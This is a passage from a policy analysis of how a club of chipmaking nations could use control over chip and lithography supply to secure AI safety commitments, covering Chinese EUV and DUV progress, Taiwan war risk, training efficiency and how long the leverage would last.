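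Even after a prototype makes working chips, commercial production is a long way off. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives the best public estimate of the remaining time. It matches each Chinese machine to the ASML machine it most resembles, then adds the years ASML and its customers needed from that point. The Chinese immersion prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's machines of 2007, which were 8 to 11 years from 7-nanometre production. The EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5-nanometre chips.

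A second method counts from the start of each industry's effort. The industry around ASML took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, to turn EUV research into 5-nanometre chips. China made EUV a goal in 2015 but began a serious effort only around 2021. If China also took 23 years, it would reach the same point in 2038 counting from the first date, or around 2044 counting from the second.

| Milestone | Expected date | Who expects it |
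|---|---|---|
| China makes immersion DUV machines in high volume | Within 2 to 5 years | UBS |
| Chinese immersion machines make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| The EUV prototype makes working chips | 2028, or more realistically 2030 | Official target and insiders, via Jacobs |
| China makes a commercially viable EUV machine | Not within 10 years | UBS |
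| Chinese EUV machines make 5-nanometre chips on a commercial scale | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

The forecasts for immersion machines disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different milestones, and making machines in volume is easier than making them good enough for 7-nanometre chips. AI Futures Project's dates are based on one company's history and predate the July news, so they could be several years off.

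China could develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches failed, such as using xenon instead of tin in the light source. It can hire ASML's former staff and take apart ASML's machines, and its national chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase. More capable AI could also speed up the research, so the technology the club wants to control may help countries outside it build their own chipmaking machines.

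ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China has barely any equivalent for some of them. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the photoresists for the older DUV machines. Their EUV light sources are also weak. Landau Flint, a Chinese company that exhibited a prototype in October 2026, lists one of its models at just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company's staff expect series production in three to five years.

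CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says that rumours of Chinese lithography advances, including false claims of 5-nanometre capability, have circulated for years, which is another reason for caution. Orders from chipmakers would be better evidence of such advances than exhibitions.

EUV will probably remain beyond China's reach for at least a decade, but immersion DUV may not. The main constraint on China's use of immersion DUV could be servicing. IO+ reports that the Chinese chipmakers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining them.

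### Chipmaking moves between the members

TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona. This does not help states outside the club, because the new factories still depend on Dutch lithography, Japanese materials and mostly Korean memory, and the American government can control the factories' exports.

If the United States could make more of its own processors, it would depend less on Taiwan to carry out a threat against China. It would also have less to fear from the other four members if they tried to make it accept the safety rules. This would worry Taiwan, where many people think their factories give Washington a reason to defend them. A Taiwanese government that felt less secure might be less willing to let the club sell chips to China on any terms.

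Factories outside the five would weaken the club more. Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated so that new chips stay easy to track, and would allow chipmaking tools to spread only to places likely to accept inspections later. This condition would exclude few friendly countries today, but it gives the members a reason to ask states such as India for commitments before helping them build advanced factories, when the offer of help is worth most.

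### War over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could destroy much of the chip supply that the club was meant to ration. If Taiwan makes 90 per cent of advanced processors and its factories stopped, Nvidia's output would at first fall from 23 million H100 equivalents to about 2.3 million, which would be less than 3 times Huawei's output instead of 26 times. If 30 per cent of TSMC's production were already in Arizona, Nvidia's output would fall only to about 8.5 million, nearly ten times Huawei's.

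These figures don't account for the time other factories would need to take over designs, or for the damage to Chinese production if the members stopped supplying all parts and servicing. But members that were short of chips would have few to offer an outsider in return for safer AI.

War would also end the talks that conditional access relies on. Barnett expects that an open conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and push both to develop more advanced AI in the hope of a military advantage. A club might survive as an alliance, but it would go back to denying chips instead of offering them on conditions.

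Nobody can give a reliable probability that China will invade Taiwan. American officials have said that Xi told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, which does not mean he has decided to do so. Even a 2 per cent chance each year would mean an 18 per cent chance over ten years, so a club that planned to rely on Taiwanese chips for a decade would be taking a considerable risk.

### Training with fewer chips

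Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year, but the fall may be much faster. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The estimates vary widely partly because researchers measure ability and computing differently.

The club's control over chips would weaken much faster at one end of the range than at the other. A training run of 10^26 calculations takes about 3,200 H100s running for a year. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year, a developer could do it with about 350 chips after two years and 40 after four. If it falls sixtyfold a year, about 50 chips would be enough after one year, and one chip after two.

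Better methods make every chip more productive, including those an outsider would get by complying, so access to chips could become more valuable. The threat to withhold them might therefore still persuade an outsider to comply, but the members could no longer rely on a shortage of chips to stop a reckless developer. In MIRI's proposed agreement, a technical body could lower the training limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, for up to 30 days unless the governing council objected. That would help keep the limits current, but it would not make small clusters easier to find.

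Spreading training over many small clusters would have a similar effect, and Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring starts. They could also ask internet providers to look for the data traffic of a training run, but a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. Each of these responses makes the rules more intrusive, which raises d, the cost of complying.

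The club has the least control once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse each of these changes. He based the ratings on his own judgement, without calculations.

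| Change | How easily governments could reverse it |
|---|---|
| Too many existing chips become untraceable | With difficulty |
| Governments can no longer track new chips | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train efficiently across many sites | With difficulty |
| Training methods improve | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| The world divides into more rival powers, or the United States and China fight | With difficulty |
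| States refuse inspections | Reversible |
| Governments are unwilling to enforce the rules | Reversible |

An election or a frightening accident can remove the political obstacles in the last two rows, but it can't reverse the technical changes. A club that waited for political agreement might therefore get it after controlling chips had stopped being an effective way to enforce rules. Barnett also argues that governments won't recognise the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many.

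### Whether controls speed up replacement

The Dutch government fears that tighter controls would accelerate China's own chip industry, according to IO+. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2023 that China would develop chipmaking machines itself if it could not buy them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies drive and government support, according to *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026). ASML and Nvidia both want to sell to China, but their argument could still be right.

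Advocates of controls answer that China was already trying to build its own chipmaking machines. It launched a programme to build DUV machines in 2002, renewed it in 2008 and included EUV in its industrial plan of 2015, years before the broad American controls of October 2022. They also argue that the controls have delayed China by years. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC's best process in mass production is still in that class. Epoch AI concludes that controls have made Huawei's progress far harder, slower and more expensive without stopping it.

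The history suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. China had the ambition and the money before 2022, but its toolmakers lacked customers. SMEE, its original lithography company, has sold almost none of its 90-nanometre machines, because Chinese factories preferred ASML's. A machine improves mainly through use in a working factory, so each ASML machine sold to China took away a Chinese competitor's chance to improve its own. The controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers, and according to AI Futures Project, Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools sold much more as factories replaced foreign suppliers.

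Some of the timing also supports the Dutch view. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020, and Huawei then turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers. The toolmaker SiCarrier started in 2021 and its subsidiary Yuliangsheng in 2022. Yuliangsheng's engineers later worked on the immersion machines now in production.

The size of the effect is much harder to measure. Chinese firms' share of the dry etching market grew from about 2 to 11 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while they remained almost absent from advanced lithography. This is roughly what one would expect if controls had created customers for Chinese etching tools while ASML could still sell some immersion machines. But etching tools are also easier to copy than lithography machines, and part of the growth came before October 2022. Comparing similar tools that Washington controlled at different dates would give a better estimate.

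China's move to domestic chips may no longer depend on Washington. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, think the move is now irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. They may be boasting, but Beijing's behaviour fits their claim. It kept most H200 chips out in 2026 although Washington had agreed to sell them, so it was willing to go short of chips to help its own industry. Selling chips freely would therefore keep China dependent on the United States only if Beijing let them in.

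The dispute affects the two kinds of policy differently. Under denial, every year in which China has fewer chips counts as a gain, even if China becomes self-sufficient sooner. A safety club needs China to want its members' chips when the club makes its offer. If the controls made China self-sufficient sooner, they reduced the leverage that the club might have used.

The starting level of s matters as well as its growth. Suppose s starts at 0.2 and grows by 0.05 a year with controls on tools. With free sales, it would have grown by only 0.03 a year but started at 0.4, because China would have built more factories with the tools. In this example, s passes 0.56 after about seven years with controls, compared with five and a half with free sales. Controls on tools can thus prolong the club's leverage even if they also speed up Chinese toolmakers.

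Controls on finished chips are harder to defend on these grounds. A buyer cannot use an imported Nvidia chip to make more chips, and each sale takes revenue from Huawei. A club that wanted to slow the erosion of its control would rather sell chips than tools, as long as it could stop selling when the buyer broke the rules.

### How many years the threat would last

In the earlier example, access is worth 100, the outsider loses a net 35 by complying, and q is the chance that the members carry out their threat. The next table shows how many years pass before the outsider prefers to refuse, assuming s starts at 0.2.

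| Chance of being cut off (q) | Highest s at which it complies | s grows by 0.03 a year | s grows by 0.05 a year | s grows by 0.10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 15 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 12 years | 7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 7 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |

Credibility can make more difference than technology. If replacement grows by 0.05 a year, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens the club's control by more than five years. Doubling that rate to 0.10, with q still at 0.8, shortens it by less than four. A quarrel between the members, or a trade deal that suspends the controls, can lower q that much in a week. The members can restore q later, but they can't undo what Chinese engineers have learned about building the machines.

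China is probably further along than the outsider in the table. If its s is 0.44, as in the calculation for 2026, and grows by 0.05 a year, China would comply for only about two and a half years. The expected dip in its memory supply could extend that period a little.

The control could last longer if AI became more valuable. If access became 10 per cent more valuable each year while the cost of complying stayed the same, an outsider starting at 0.2 would comply for about 13 and a half years instead of seven. But the outsider would probably lose more from a ban on training beyond some limit as AI became more valuable, so its d might rise along with v.

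### Acting early and using the threat sparingly

The longer the members take to negotiate a club, the less time they have to use their control over chipmaking. If the outsider would comply only for the next seven years and the members took three to agree on their terms, four years of compliance would remain. Starting early also lets inspectors learn their work while clusters are still large enough to find. MIRI also advises starting early on its own proposed agreement, because better algorithms and hardware make enforcement harder every year.

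But the members can act early without cutting anyone off. Carrying out the threat gives the outsider the strongest reason to find a replacement. Suppose the members stop all servicing after two years, when s is 0.30, and this raises the growth of s from 0.05 to 0.10 a year. Then s passes 0.56 about four and a half years from the start instead of seven. A ban on servicing Chinese machines, like the one in the MATCH Act, could use up the members' leverage this way without getting them a safety commitment.

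Members would also weaken their leverage if they used chip controls to settle disputes about tariffs or minerals. Beijing would have the same reason to become self-sufficient, and would come to expect new demands whenever it met the old ones. The United States has used them in trade bargaining several times since 2025, so the club would start having already lost some credibility.

The members' remaining leverage would last longer if they asked for less. If registering large clusters meant a net loss of 5 for the outsider instead of 35, it would comply until s reached about 0.94, which is nearly 15 years away at the middle rate. A registration rule agreed in 2027 could therefore remain enforceable after the members had lost the leverage to enforce a limit on training.

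China would probably have to agree to a limit on training while it still needed the members' chips, and it would need a reason to keep the limit afterwards. The most plausible reason is that the United States would limit itself equally, because that reason does not depend on China needing the chips. If China agreed, it would also add its own chip industry to the club's. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, no other country could make the best AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The five members could then lose their leverage over China but keep it over nearly everyone else.
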